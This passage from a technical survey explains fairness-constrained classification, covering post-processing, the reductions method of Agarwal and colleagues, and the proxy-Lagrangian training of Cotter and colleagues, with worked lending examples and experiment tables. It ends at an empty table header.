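
The problem in this example comes entirely from the restriction. Without it, the best linear score is about 0.03 + 0.28X + 0.67G, which reproduces the four values in the table. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough, because the best score would then give the record a weight of about 0.008, and separate thresholds could pick out the clean records. The example therefore works only if the model is so constrained that it drops a useful feature entirely. This might happen in a short scorecard, but it is less likely in a large model with many features. *Fairness in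 Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) describes it as unclear how often the problem arises in practice, and Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of it in their datasets.

Globus-Harris and colleagues worked out a condition, called multicalibration, for scores that are not Bayes-optimal. Among people with the same score, the score must equal the repayment rate within each group, among those whom each model in a chosen class would approve, and within the overlaps of these sets. The one-feature score fails this test because it gives everyone in A 0.9, while 97% of those with clean records repay and 69% of the others do.

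They proved that post-processing a suitably multicalibrated score gives a classifier nearly as accurate as the best fair model in the class. The main proof covers false positive rates, and an appendix extends it to other criteria. The guarantee is loose. Even when the permitted miscalibration is 0.0001, the bound allows about four percentage points of extra error. Training such a score takes roughly as much data and computation as solving one fairness-constrained problem, but the lender can reuse the score for any tolerance. The extra work happens during training, as Woodworth and colleagues wanted, but it serves to make the score accurate for more kinds of people. The lender equalizes error rates only afterwards.

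### Constraining first and correcting afterwards

Woodworth and colleagues did not reject post-processing altogether. Their remedy uses it as the last of two steps, after the lender has split its data in half:

1. On one half, choose the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those whose equalized-odds gap in that half is below a small tolerance.
2. On the other half, adjust this classifier's decisions at random, using the four probabilities from the method of Hardt and colleagues, to reduce the gap further.

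With the clean-record applicants, step 1 would choose the rule based on records, and step 2 would have little left to do.

Step 2 is needed because step 1 can overfit. A lender that searches through many classifiers tends to find one whose error rates match in the sample by luck. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the true gap in error rates after step 1 can grow with the number of classifiers searched. Step 2 chooses only four numbers, using fresh data, so its guarantee on the gap does not depend on how complex the original class was.

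The correction adds little error if step 1 has left only a small gap. Woodworth and colleagues show that removing a gap of α from a yes-or-no classifier adds at most α to its error. If the classifier is at least as good as chance in each group, the lender can randomize decisions to give both groups the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates. No rate gets worse by more than α, so the error rises by at most α. For the classifier that approves all of A and none of B, the gap is 1, so the bound is uninformative, and the correction adds 0.4 to the error.

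How much data this takes depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome. Suppose the lender wants to distinguish a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, and to be wrong with probability at most δ. If P is the share of applicants in the rarest combination, a sufficient sample size is

n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 41,000 applicants when each combination makes up a quarter of the total, as in the original lending example. In the clean-record example, repayers in B are only 5% of applicants, so the number rises to about 207,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and a lender would often need far fewer applicants, but the number needed will always depend on how rare the rarest combination is.

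### A hard problem and an easier substitute

Step 1 is hard to carry out because finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is intractable for almost any interesting class of models, even without a fairness constraint. The usual workaround is to replace 0-1 loss with a convex loss that computers can minimize efficiently. Woodworth and colleagues proved that this isn't enough when the classifier must also satisfy equalized odds. They considered linear scores with hinge loss and applied the constraint only to the final yes-or-no decisions. If a standard assumption about the hardness of certain logic problems holds, finding a predictor within ⅛ of the best hinge loss and with an equalized odds gap below ⅛ takes exponential time in the worst case.

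The proof takes a prediction problem believed to be hard and uses its population as one of the two groups. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a predictor with low loss and nearly equal error rates must also be accurate in the hard group. A fast method for fair learning would therefore solve the hard problem. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out methods that work well on ordinary data without a guarantee.

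To get a problem that computers can solve, Woodworth and colleagues weakened the criterion. Their relaxation, "equalized correlations", looks only at variances and covariances. For a score R, it requires

Cov(R, G) × Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) × Cov(Y, G)

The relaxation allows the score to correlate with group membership only to the extent explained by the correlation of each with the outcome. For a linear score, this is a single linear equation in the weights, so the lender can minimize any convex loss subject to it. With squared loss and jointly Gaussian data, the relaxation is equivalent to equalized odds for linear scores. In other settings it is generally weaker, and a score can satisfy it even when error rates at a given threshold differ between groups.

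For the clean-record applicants, the equation forces the weight on group membership to zero, and the best remaining score is 0.6X + 0.2. The lender can get this score without retraining by multiplying the unconstrained linear score by about 2.14, subtracting 1.42G and adding a constant. Woodworth and colleagues proved that such a correction always exists for linear scores under squared loss, and that it needs only the score, the group and their covariances with the outcome. So for the version of the problem that their paper makes tractable, adjusting after training does as well as training with the constraint. The result assumes a linear model with no limit on its weights, so it doesn't conflict with their example of a restricted one.

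### What training with every feature can add

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, asked more generally when a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and whether in-processing has an advantage. In one of their examples, 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in the first group have a certain feature, compared with 20% of repayers and 70% of defaulters in the second. If the lender approves either the people with the feature or the people without it, the possible pairs of false and true positive rates are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) in the first group and (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8) in the second. No pair is available in both groups, so without a lottery the lender can satisfy equalized odds only by approving everyone or no one. With a lottery in the second group, the lender can reach (0.4, 0.6) there too.

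They simulated 500 people from this distribution. Plain logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.71 and a gap of 1. A deterministic fair method lowered accuracy to 0.55 and the gap to 0.34, while a randomized one lowered accuracy to 0.54 and the gap to 0.03.

Tang and Zhang also state that post-processing any informative yes-or-no predictor can give a fair classifier that is still informative. Their proof assumes that the true positive rate differs from the false positive rate within every group. It therefore does not cover the clean-record example, where the classifier is right 90% of the time but becomes worthless once corrected. That classifier approves all of A, so both of its rates are 1 in that group.

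They mainly compare two lenders. The first trains a classifier with the constraint and every feature available, and the second post-processes the decisions of the best unconstrained classifier. They proved that the second lender faces the same constraints plus one more. Among people in the same group with the same original decision, it must approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate, because it has no information to tell them apart. In-processing can therefore never do worse, and the two perform equally well when the extra constraint does not rule out the best rule. For the clean-record applicants, it does rule out the best rule, which approves 80% of repayers in A but only 20% of defaulters.

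This theorem supports training-time methods less than it first appears to. It compares the best possible classifiers, so it ignores overfitting and the difficulty of finding the constrained optimum. It also concerns post-processed decisions, and Tang and Zhang say that it does not contradict the optimality of thresholds on a Bayes-optimal score.

### How accuracy falls as the gap closes

The same theory can describe how much accuracy is lost when a disparity is reduced but not eliminated. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that the curve of lowest possible error against permitted disparity is convex for a family of measures that includes the gap in true positive rates. Each further reduction of the same size therefore raises the lowest possible error by at least as much as the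 one before. In the clean-record example, the increase is constant, which is the mildest case. If the lender allows an equalized-odds gap of r, its lowest possible error is 0.2 − 0.1r, so every reduction of 0.1 in the gap raises the error by one percentage point.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, found an almost flat curve for equalized odds and took it as evidence that the criterion does not inherently reduce accuracy. To calculate the curve, they chose the true and false positive rates that maximize accuracy, subject to a limit on the gap. They allowed any rates that kept accuracy, overall and in each group, no higher than unconstrained training achieves.

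This gives an upper limit that real classifiers may be unable to reach. In the clean-record example, unconstrained accuracy is 0.9 in both groups. True positive rates of 0.9 and false positive rates of 0.1 in each group would satisfy all these conditions with no gap, so the curve would stay flat at 0.9. The best fair classifier has an accuracy of 0.8, so a curve calculated this way can be flat even when fairness substantially reduces accuracy.

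Chai and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy an actual model would lose if the gap were closed completely, assuming that its raw outputs follow normal distributions with equal variance for every combination of group and outcome. The estimated loss was 1.3 percentage points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA (celebrity photographs labelled for attractiveness, with sex as the group) and 4.4 on Adult.

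Their experiments compared several ways of closing the gap in neural networks. One method randomly changes decisions, and another sets group-specific thresholds. Their own method retrains the last layer with a separate constant for each group, and includes group-specific thresholds as a special case. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the remaining gap in brackets. They measure the gap as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, so it can be up to twice the equalized-odds gap used elsewhere.

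| Dataset | No constraint | Random changes | Thresholds | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6 (0.39) | 62.3 (0.10) | 63.6 (0.02) | 63.9 (0.01) |
| CelebA | 82.7 (0.26) | 79.6 (0.12) | 80.8 (0.05) | 81.5 (0.03) |
| Adult | 85.2 (0.21) | 82.1 (0.11) | 82.1 (0.03) | 83.5 (0.03) |

Thresholds left much smaller gaps than random changes on all three datasets and were at least as accurate. Retraining was more accurate than thresholds by 0.3 to 1.3 points. These are averages of only three runs, and the threshold method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.3 points across them, so the advantage of retraining could be due to chance.

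## Reweighted training: the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues

Woodworth and colleagues wanted to impose the constraint during training, but they also proved that doing so can be intractable. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) leaves the hard step, fitting a classifier, to the lender's existing learning algorithm. The method trains an ordinary classifier many times on the same data, and after each round it reweights the examples according to which error rates still differ between groups. It works with any algorithm that accepts example weights, such as logistic regression or boosted decision trees, and that algorithm needs no information about groups or fairness.

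### Error rates as linear constraints

A true positive rate is an average. Score each applicant 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and B's true positive rate is the average score among B's repayers. Agarwal and colleagues call this a conditional moment. They require each group's average to be within c of the average for all groups together, which takes two inequalities for B's repayers:

TPR in B − overall TPR ≤ c

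overall TPR − TPR in B ≤ c

Group A's repayers and the defaulters in each group also need a pair of inequalities each, so two groups give eight inequalities in total. In the running example, the overall true positive rate is 0.7 and the overall false positive rate is 0.25. Each group's true positive rate differs from the overall one by 0.1, and its false positive rate differs by 0.05.

The largest deviation is therefore 0.1, although the equalized-odds gap is 0.2. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, also warns that in one software version of the method, the difference between two groups can be up to twice the bound the user sets. A lender can be sure of a gap of at most 0.1 only by setting c to 0.05.

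The inequalities are linear in the sense that if the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between two classifiers, every error rate, including the overall one, is the average of the two classifiers' rates. This holds because each rate is an average over a fixed set of people, such as B's repayers. The method also covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it cannot handle predictive parity because that takes an average over approved applicants, a set that changes with the classifier.

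### A game between a classifier and its penalties

The lender wants the mixture of classifiers with the lowest error that satisfies all eight inequalities. The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace each constraint with a penalty. Give constraint k a multiplier λₖ, which cannot be negative, and write vₖ for the left-hand side of its inequality. The Lagrangian is

L = error + sum over k of λₖ × (vₖ − c)

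If c = 0 and the only penalty is on B's low true positive rate, the lender's present model has L = 0.275 + 0.1λ, because its error is 0.275 and its deviation is 0.1. Equalizing both rates with thresholds gave an error of 0.35 and no deviation, so L = 0.35 for any multiplier λ. The fair rule therefore has the lower L once λ exceeds 0.75.

Nobody knows the right multipliers in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find them by treating L as the payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, call the players the learner and the auditor. The learner chooses a mixture of classifiers to make L small, and the auditor chooses multipliers to make it large. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, and the learner's mixture solves the lender's problem, apart from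 a small constraint violation that depends on a cap on the auditor's multipliers.

The cap, K, is the largest allowed sum of the multipliers. Without it, the auditor could set an unlimited penalty for the slightest violation, and the algorithm might never finish. With K = 10, exceeding a constraint's limit by 0.1 adds a penalty of at most 1. The error can never be more than 1, so reducing it cannot offset the full penalty for a larger excess, but it might for a smaller one. A higher cap enforces the constraints more strictly and takes longer.

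### One round of the algorithm

The auditor keeps a running total θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Set the multipliers to λₖ = K × exp(θₖ) / (1 + sum of exp(θ) over all constraints).
2. Use the multipliers to compute the cost of approving and the cost of refusing each person in the training data.
3. Train a classifier on these costs with the ordinary weighted learning algorithm.
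4. Measure the new classifier's violations and add η × (vₖ − c) to each θₖ, where η is a learning rate.
5. Average all the classifiers so far, and all the multipliers so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from these averages.

In the first round every multiplier is the same, K/9 with two groups. The penalties for being above and below the overall rate cancel, so this round just trains the base model. After that, a constraint that the classifiers keep violating gains weight exponentially, which gives the algorithm its name, exponentiated gradient. The algorithm returns a randomized classifier. For each applicant, the lender draws one of the stored classifiers at random and follows its decision.

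Step 2 needs a formula. For each group and outcome, let λ(g, y) be the multiplier for being above the overall rate minus the one for being below it. It is positive if the auditor wants fewer approvals in that set of people and negative if it wants more. Let p(g, y) be the share of all training examples in group g with outcome y, and p(y) the share with outcome y in any group. For someone in group g with outcome y:

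cost of refusing = 1 for a repayer, 0 for a defaulter

cost of approving = (0 for a repayer, 1 for a defaulter) + λ(g, y)/p(g, y) − (sum of λ(a, y) over all groups a)/p(y)

The example's weight is the difference between the two costs, and its training label is whichever decision is cheaper.

In the running example, each combination of group and outcome makes up a quarter of the applicants, so each outcome makes up half. Suppose the multiplier on B's repayers is −0.1 and the rest are zero. Approving a repayer in B then costs −0.1/0.25 + 0.1/0.5 = −0.2. Refusing the same person costs 1, so the weight is the difference, 1.2. Approving a repayer in A costs 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, because each such approval raises the overall rate that B has to match, and the weight is 0.8. Defaulters keep a weight of 1. Training the next classifier therefore penalizes refusing a repayer in B more than refusing one in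 A.

With a multiplier of −0.6, the cost of approving a repayer in A would be 1.2, which is higher than the cost of refusing one. The algorithm would then relabel A's repayers as people to refuse, with a weight of 0.2. So the method can level down, as threshold adjustment can.

### What the weights do to the decisions

If the model is flexible enough to learn each applicant's true probability of repaying, and group membership is one of its inputs, these weights amount to group-specific thresholds. With weights of 1.2 and 1, approving an applicant in B who repays with probability r has a lower expected weighted error than rejecting them when 1.2r is greater than 1 − r, or r is above 0.45. In A the condition is 0.8r greater than 1 − r, or r above 0.56. The lender could get the same rule by training one model and setting a separate threshold for each group, as we would expect from the theorem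 of Hardt and colleagues.

The methods can give different results when the model is group-blind or too simple. A group-blind model cannot apply a weight of 1.2 to one group and 0.8 to the other, so it in effect uses an average of the two. If repayers with a certain kind of file are 90% likely to be in B, their average weight is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.16, and the threshold for that kind of file is about 0.46. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the general form of this rule for any number of outcomes. Training on reweighted data can also shift a simple model, such as a linear one with the same feature weights for both groups, towards features that predict better in B. Adjusting the model's finished scores cannot produce that shift.

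Reweighting also solves the clean-record example of Woodworth and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier's decisions were beyond repair. Put a multiplier of −0.15 on B's repayers and 0.15 on A's defaulters. These are the two small sets, each only 5% of applicants, and the formula gives them a weight of 3.7, while the other two sets get 0.7. Multiplying the original head counts by these weights gives:

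| Group | Record | Repayers, weighted | Defaulters, weighted | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 252 | 37 | Approve |
| A | Not clean | 63 | 148 | Refuse |
| B | Clean | 148 | 63 | Approve |
| B | Not clean | 37 | 252 | Refuse |

The best classifier on the weighted data approves exactly the people with clean records, which is the fair rule with an error of 0.2. The lender gets this rule from an algorithm that outputs only yes or no, without the scores that setting thresholds would require.

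### How many rounds, and how good the result

With g groups and a suitable learning rate, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the algorithm stops after at most

16 × K² × ln(4g + 1) / ν²

rounds. With two groups, K = 10 and ν = 0.1, that is about 350,000, and each round trains the model once for step 3 and again for the stopping test. This is a worst case, and the version by Boubekraoui and colleagues simply takes a maximum number of rounds as one of its settings. The number of groups matters little: going from two to ten raises the bound by a factor of 1.7.

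A second theorem concerns new applicants. It compares the mixture with the best one possible, meaning the most accurate mixture of classifiers of the same type that meets the constraints in the whole population. For most common types of classifier and n training examples, with high probability:

error ≤ best possible error + 2ν + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

deviation for group g and outcome y ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/K + a term that shrinks like 1/√n(g, y)

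Here n(g, y) is the number of training examples in group g with outcome y. The uncertainty about the overall error depends on the size of the whole dataset, while the uncertainty about each deviation depends on n(g, y). Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants like those in the clean-record example. Only 500 of them are repayers in B, so the uncertainty about B's true positive rate is on the scale of 1/√500, or 0.045, compared with 0.01 for the overall error. The theorem also requires the lender to allow more slack for small groups during training. Otherwise the algorithm could reject a classifier that is fair in the population because it fails the test in the sample by chance.

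The remaining terms, 2ν and (1 + 2ν)/K, come from stopping early and capping the multipliers. The lender can make them as small as it likes by raising K and lowering ν, which takes more rounds. If it adjusts K and ν so that these terms shrink as fast as the sampling error when the data grow, the bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of the sample size.

All of this assumes that step 3 finds the best possible classifier for the weighted data. Logistic regression is not guaranteed to do so, because it minimizes a convex stand-in for the number of mistakes. This assumption also explains why the result is consistent with the hardness proof of Woodworth and colleagues. The number of rounds is manageable, but a single round may require solving an intractable problem. Boubekraoui and colleagues give a version of the convergence result for a learner that misses the optimum by some amount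 in each round. That error carries over into the final guarantee and is hard to measure.

### Grid search for a single classifier

Some lenders will not accept a randomized classifier. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that avoids solving the two-player game. The lender trains one classifier for each point on a grid of multipliers and keeps the one with the trade-off it prefers between accuracy and fairness. The resulting classifier is deterministic, but it may be slightly less accurate or modestly violate the constraints.

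With two groups, the grid has only two dimensions, one for repayers and one for defaulters. The adjustments to the two groups' weights have to balance, so if the lender in the running example gives B's repayers a weight of 1.2, A's repayers get 0.8. Twenty values in each dimension make 400 models, which is feasible for logistic regression. Four groups need six dimensions, or 64 million models at twenty values each. Agarwal and colleagues called this "prohibitively costly" and did not attempt it.

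Zhang and colleagues get a deterministic classifier without a grid search by running the game to the end, fixing the multipliers at their average and training one last model on the resulting costs. This works with many groups, but the last model can violate the constraints even when the mixture satisfies them. At equilibrium, classifiers that violate a constraint in opposite directions often score equally well on the learner's objective, and the mixture satisfies the constraint only because the violations cancel.

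### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with a random 75% of each for training and the rest for testing.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex; in a second test, sex combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Recidivism | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
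| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |

Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as the base learners and ran the reduction with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, producing a curve of error against unfairness. They measured unfairness as the largest deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate, so the equalized-odds gap between two groups could be up to twice as large. For equalized odds, they compared the reduction mainly with the score-based post-processing of Hardt and colleagues, which they applied only at exact equality. All the methods had group membership as an input because post-processing needs it. The experiments therefore did not test how well the reduction works for a lender whose model cannot use group membership as an input.

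Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where error had the largest relative increase. The reduction matched or beat every other method, up to statistical uncertainty. Post-processing made the deviations statistically indistinguishable from zero on the test data, but it sometimes had higher error than the reduction at a statistically similar disparity. Grid search occasionally failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its results on the test data were very close to the full algorithm's.

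This is weaker evidence for training-time methods than it looks. The study plotted one point per dataset for post-processing and a whole curve for the reduction, so it doesn't show which is better for a lender that would tolerate a gap of 0.05. Even near a gap of zero, the comparison is not quite like for like. The COMPAS test set has about 2,000 people, and a deviation too small to detect in a sample of that size may still allow some gain in accuracy. The reduction also produces a mixture of several models, which can be a more expressive classifier than the single model that post-processing started from. Cruz and Hardt later found the opposite ranking in a much larger comparison.

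Boubekraoui and colleagues reran the original algorithm on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, using logistic regression and three measures of unfairness. Each of the nine combinations of dataset and measure has its own Pareto frontier. The equalized-odds version was on eight of these frontiers, and a version for demographic parity was on six. Reaching a frontier was easy, however, because each comparison included only four models, none of them post-processed. The unconstrained model was on all nine because it was the most accurate.

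### Stability

In the same study, Boubekraoui and colleagues varied the tolerance and the learning rate on seven datasets with three or more possible outcomes. The results hardly changed on most of them. They were least stable on the two datasets with the most outcomes, where a tolerance below 0.05 made the overall score worse. Versions of the reduction did better than a method that rebalances the data before training when the learner was boosted trees, but worse when it was random forests. These results don't show whether two runs with the same settings would treat the same applicant alike. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that fairness interventions tuned only for accuracy and group fairness can make individual decisions more arbitrary, in that equally good models disagree about more people.

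A neural network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly. Its true positive rate on the training data is then 1 and its false positive rate 0 in every group, so the auditor has nothing to penalize, even if the network is unfair to new people. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, ran grid search with a mid-sized image network on CelebA, predicting blond hair with sex as the group. At a tolerance of 0.01, the violation of equalized odds was 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. With logistic regression on Adult, using the full algorithm, the violation was 6.8% on the training data and 6.7% on the test data.

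Deng and colleagues reduced the network's test violation to 2.8% by changing the loss so that the decision boundary stays further from examples in small groups. They chose the settings for every method by its results on the test data, which inflates the results of all the methods, and probably those of their own most because it has more settings to tune. This can't easily explain why plain grid search failed, since its settings were chosen the same way.

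Noise in the training data can also leave the method with little effect. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports tests on synthetic records, generated with deliberate noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Exponentiated gradient consistently improved fairness a little, but less than methods that act before or after training, while grid search had almost no effect.

### Cost and use with large models

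The full algorithm trains a model in every round and has to keep the intermediate models, because the final classifier may use any of them for the next applicant. This is easy with a logistic regression with a hundred coefficients, but Deng and colleagues consider it impractical for large networks and prefer grid search, which stores a single model. Zhang and colleagues cut the training time by updating the previous round's network with a few gradient steps instead of training a new model each round. Cotter and colleagues had earlier adapted the game to gradient training in a similar way.

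Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe training-time methods as more demanding, and their theory gives little reason to prefer them. They also built a post-processing method from the same formula and proved that, with enough data, both methods approach the lowest error possible at a given level of unfairness. On US income data and Brazilian exam data, they tried training with the constraint and then post-processing. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

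A lender that uses a commercial language model usually can't reweight the model's training, because the company that owns it does not release the weights. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) applied the reduction to the model's answers instead. They described each person to the model in words, then asked how likely each outcome was and how likely the person was to belong to each group, given that outcome. For Adult, this gives four probabilities per person. They calibrated these on labelled data, used them as the only features in a small logistic regression, and ran the reduction on that regression. Each round then takes very little computation, and the language model does not change.

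They tried this with GPT-4o and three open models, alongside two other fairness algorithms. The results were generally better than mixing an unconstrained classifier with one that gives everyone the same answer. For the open models, they could also train on the network's internal representation of each person, which has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model. The handful of probabilities worked better than these representations, most likely because 2,000 training examples are too few for thousands of features.

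Leaving out the questions about group membership made the results worse in nearly all cases. That fits the blended weights described above, since a group-blind rule has to use the probability of each group given the rest of the file. COMPAS was one of the exceptions, and there the language models' answers predicted race poorly. A classifier that used them to predict race had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

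## Lagrangian constraints in gradient training: Cotter and colleagues, and FairGBM

The reductions method relies on an algorithm that finds the best classifier for weighted data, but neural networks have no such algorithm. They learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, described two obstacles to adding error-rate constraints to this training and proposed a way to overcome both.

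### Error rates have no useful gradient

An error rate is a count divided by the size of a group. If the lender changes a network's weights very slightly, usually nobody's score crosses the threshold, so the true and false positive rates stay the same. The gradient of each rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smoother function of the score. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. For a repayer with score s, the hinge function replaces the count of 0 or 1 with max(0, 1 − s). A repayer who scores −0.5 is refused, which counts as 1, but the hinge value is 1.5. One who scores 0.5 is approved, which counts as 0, but the hinge value is 0.5.

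Two groups can have equal stand-ins but different true positive rates. Suppose each group has ten repayers. In A all ten score 0.5, so the lender approves them all and the average hinge is 0.5. In B eight score 1, which adds nothing to the hinge, and two score −1.5, which adds 2.5 each. The average is again 0.5, but the true positive rate is 1 in A and 0.8 in B. The stand-in can also show a gap when the rates are equal. If A's repayers all scored 1 and B's all scored 0.1, the lender would approve everyone, but the stand-in would show a gap of 0.9.

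Zafar and colleagues had earlier limited the covariance between group membership and the score. With two groups, zero covariance means both have the same average score, a condition that is easy to impose on a linear model. Applied to repayers, this constraint would miss the same gap, because the average score in the first example is 0.5 in both groups. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier test of demographic parity on Adult. In that test, constraining the actual rates gave a fairer linear model than the covariance constraint did and raised accuracy by up to 0.5%.

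A stand-in that is never smaller than the true violation cannot make a violated constraint look satisfied, but it is very strict. Suppose B's true positive rate must not fall too far below the overall rate. The shortfall equals the share of all repayers approved, plus the share of B's repayers refused, minus 1. The hinge version replaces each approval with max(0, 1 + s) and each refusal with max(0, 1 − s), where s is the applicant's score. If every repayer in both groups scores 0.5, the true shortfall is zero, but the hinge version gives 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.

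### A game that never settles

The second obstacle is that a neural network's loss is not convex. In a convex problem, the game between the learner and the auditor has an equilibrium in which the learner plays a single model, but without convexity such an equilibrium may not exist.

Suppose the lender's model has one adjustable setting, t, between 0 and 1. Its error is 0.30 − 0.20t², and its true positive rate is 0.2t lower in B than in A. The lender allows a gap of 0.1, so the Lagrangian is

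L = 0.30 − 0.20t² + λ × (0.2t − 0.1)

Because of the minus sign on t², the lowest value is always at t = 0 or t = 1. When λ is below 1, the learner chooses t = 1, which gives a gap of 0.2, so the auditor raises λ. Once λ is above 1, the learner switches to t = 0, the gap disappears, and the auditor lowers λ. They never settle on t = 0.5, the best single model within the limit, which has an error of 0.25.

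Choosing at random between the two extremes does better than any single model. If the lender flips a fair coin for each applicant to choose between t = 0 and t = 1, the gap is 0.1 and the error is 0.20. Cotter and colleagues give a similar example with three constraints. They also note that an equilibrium exists under general conditions if the learner can use a mixture of models. The problem also occurs on real data. When Cotter and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, its error and constraint violations oscillated.

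### Smooth constraints for one player, true rates for the other

Cotter and colleagues overcome the first obstacle by using the smooth version of each constraint only for the learner, which needs a gradient with respect to the model's weights. The auditor needs only the amount by which the current model violates each constraint, which the lender can find by counting. They call the resulting pair of objectives the proxy-Lagrangian.

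Write uₖ for the amount by which the true rates exceed the limit in constraint k, and ũₖ for the same quantity with the smooth stand-in. The auditor chooses weights λ₀, λ₁, …, λₘ, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The weight λ₀ belongs to the loss and the others to the m constraints. The objectives are:

learner minimizes λ₀ × loss + sum over k of λₖ × ũₖ

auditor maximizes sum over k of λₖ × uₖ

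The auditor keeps moving weight onto the constraint while B's actual true positive rate is too low, even if the smooth version is satisfied. When the actual rates are within their limits, it moves weight back to the loss, even if the smooth version is still violated.

Both players can gain at once in this game, unlike in the reductions method, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose B's ten repayers all score 0.1, and the learner changes the model so that eight score 1 and two score −1.5. The average hinge falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which helps the learner, but the model now refuses two repayers, which raises the auditor's payoff. Finding an equilibrium in which neither player would change strategy is thought to be intractable in general for such games, so Cotter and colleagues aim for a weaker condition that an algorithm can reach.

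That condition requires the learner to have low external regret and the auditor to have low swap regret, which is stricter. A player's external regret is how much better it would have done by sticking to the best single choice throughout. Its swap regret is how much better it would have done by consistently replacing one choice with another. For example, the auditor might have gained by moving whatever weight it gave the loss onto B's true positive rate.

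The final classifier draws each round's model with probability proportional to λ₀, the weight the auditor put on the loss in that round. That weight adds nothing to the auditor's objective, which does not include λ₀. If moving it to constraint k would not have raised the objective much, then the average of uₖ over all rounds, weighted by λ₀, must be close to zero or below it. Suppose the models from three rounds have violations of −0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, where a negative value means the model is within the limit, and λ₀ was 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The classifier uses the second model for only 6% of applicants, and the average violation is 0.006. With equal probabilities it would be 0.063.

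Cotter and colleagues proved that the mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints and that its loss is almost as low as that of the best model satisfying the smooth ones. For equal error rates, the guarantee about loss can be empty because no such model may exist. For any repayer's score s, max(0, 1 + s) and max(0, 1 − s) add up to at least 2, so the hinge version must show a shortfall of at least 1 in some group, and no model can satisfy it for every group. The bound on violations also becomes loose if the average λ₀ is close to zero, and the proof rules this out only when some model satisfies the smooth constraints by a margin. The proofs assume either convex losses or a near-perfect optimizer, and neither holds for a network trained by gradient descent. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on experiments.

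Cotter and colleagues also tried a simpler version that uses the ordinary Lagrangian and minimizes only external regret, but still gives the auditor the true rates. They had no proof that it would work, but Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019) later supplied one in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*. Their bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, more slowly than 1/√T, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds instead of four.

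### Shrinking the mixture

A mixture of hundreds of networks is awkward to store and test, so Cotter and colleagues shrink it after training. They measure the loss and the true violations of every stored model, then choose the probabilities that minimize the average loss while keeping each average violation within a small tolerance. This linear program always has a best solution that uses at most m + 1 models, where m is the number of constraints. The example with the setting t has one constraint, and its best mixture uses two models. Equalized odds for two groups, written as the eight inequalities of Agarwal and colleagues, would need at most nine models.

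The smaller mixture is at least as good as the original on the data used to choose it, because the original probabilities were among the options. It is often better, since it can drop the poor models from early in training.

### What the fairness experiments found

In the first test, Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on Adult and required the true positive rates for women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2% and the rate for Black people was only 82% of the overall rate. When both players used the hinge, a mixture of three models had an error of 15.5% and overshot the target, with the rate for Black people at 111% of the overall rate. When only the learner used the hinge, a mixture of three models kept the error at 14.2%, and the rate for Black people was 95.0% of the overall rate on the training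 data and 94.9% on the test data.

Cotter and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on seven datasets, three of them public. On Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict who will sign up for a bank product, they limited differences in the share of positive predictions across five age groups. On Adult, they used the same constraint as before. On COMPAS, they trained a network with ten hidden units and required the true positive rate for each race and sex to be at most five percentage points above the overall rate. The table shows test error in per cent and, in brackets, the largest violation in percentage points. A negative violation means every group was within its limit.

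| Method | Bank Marketing | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
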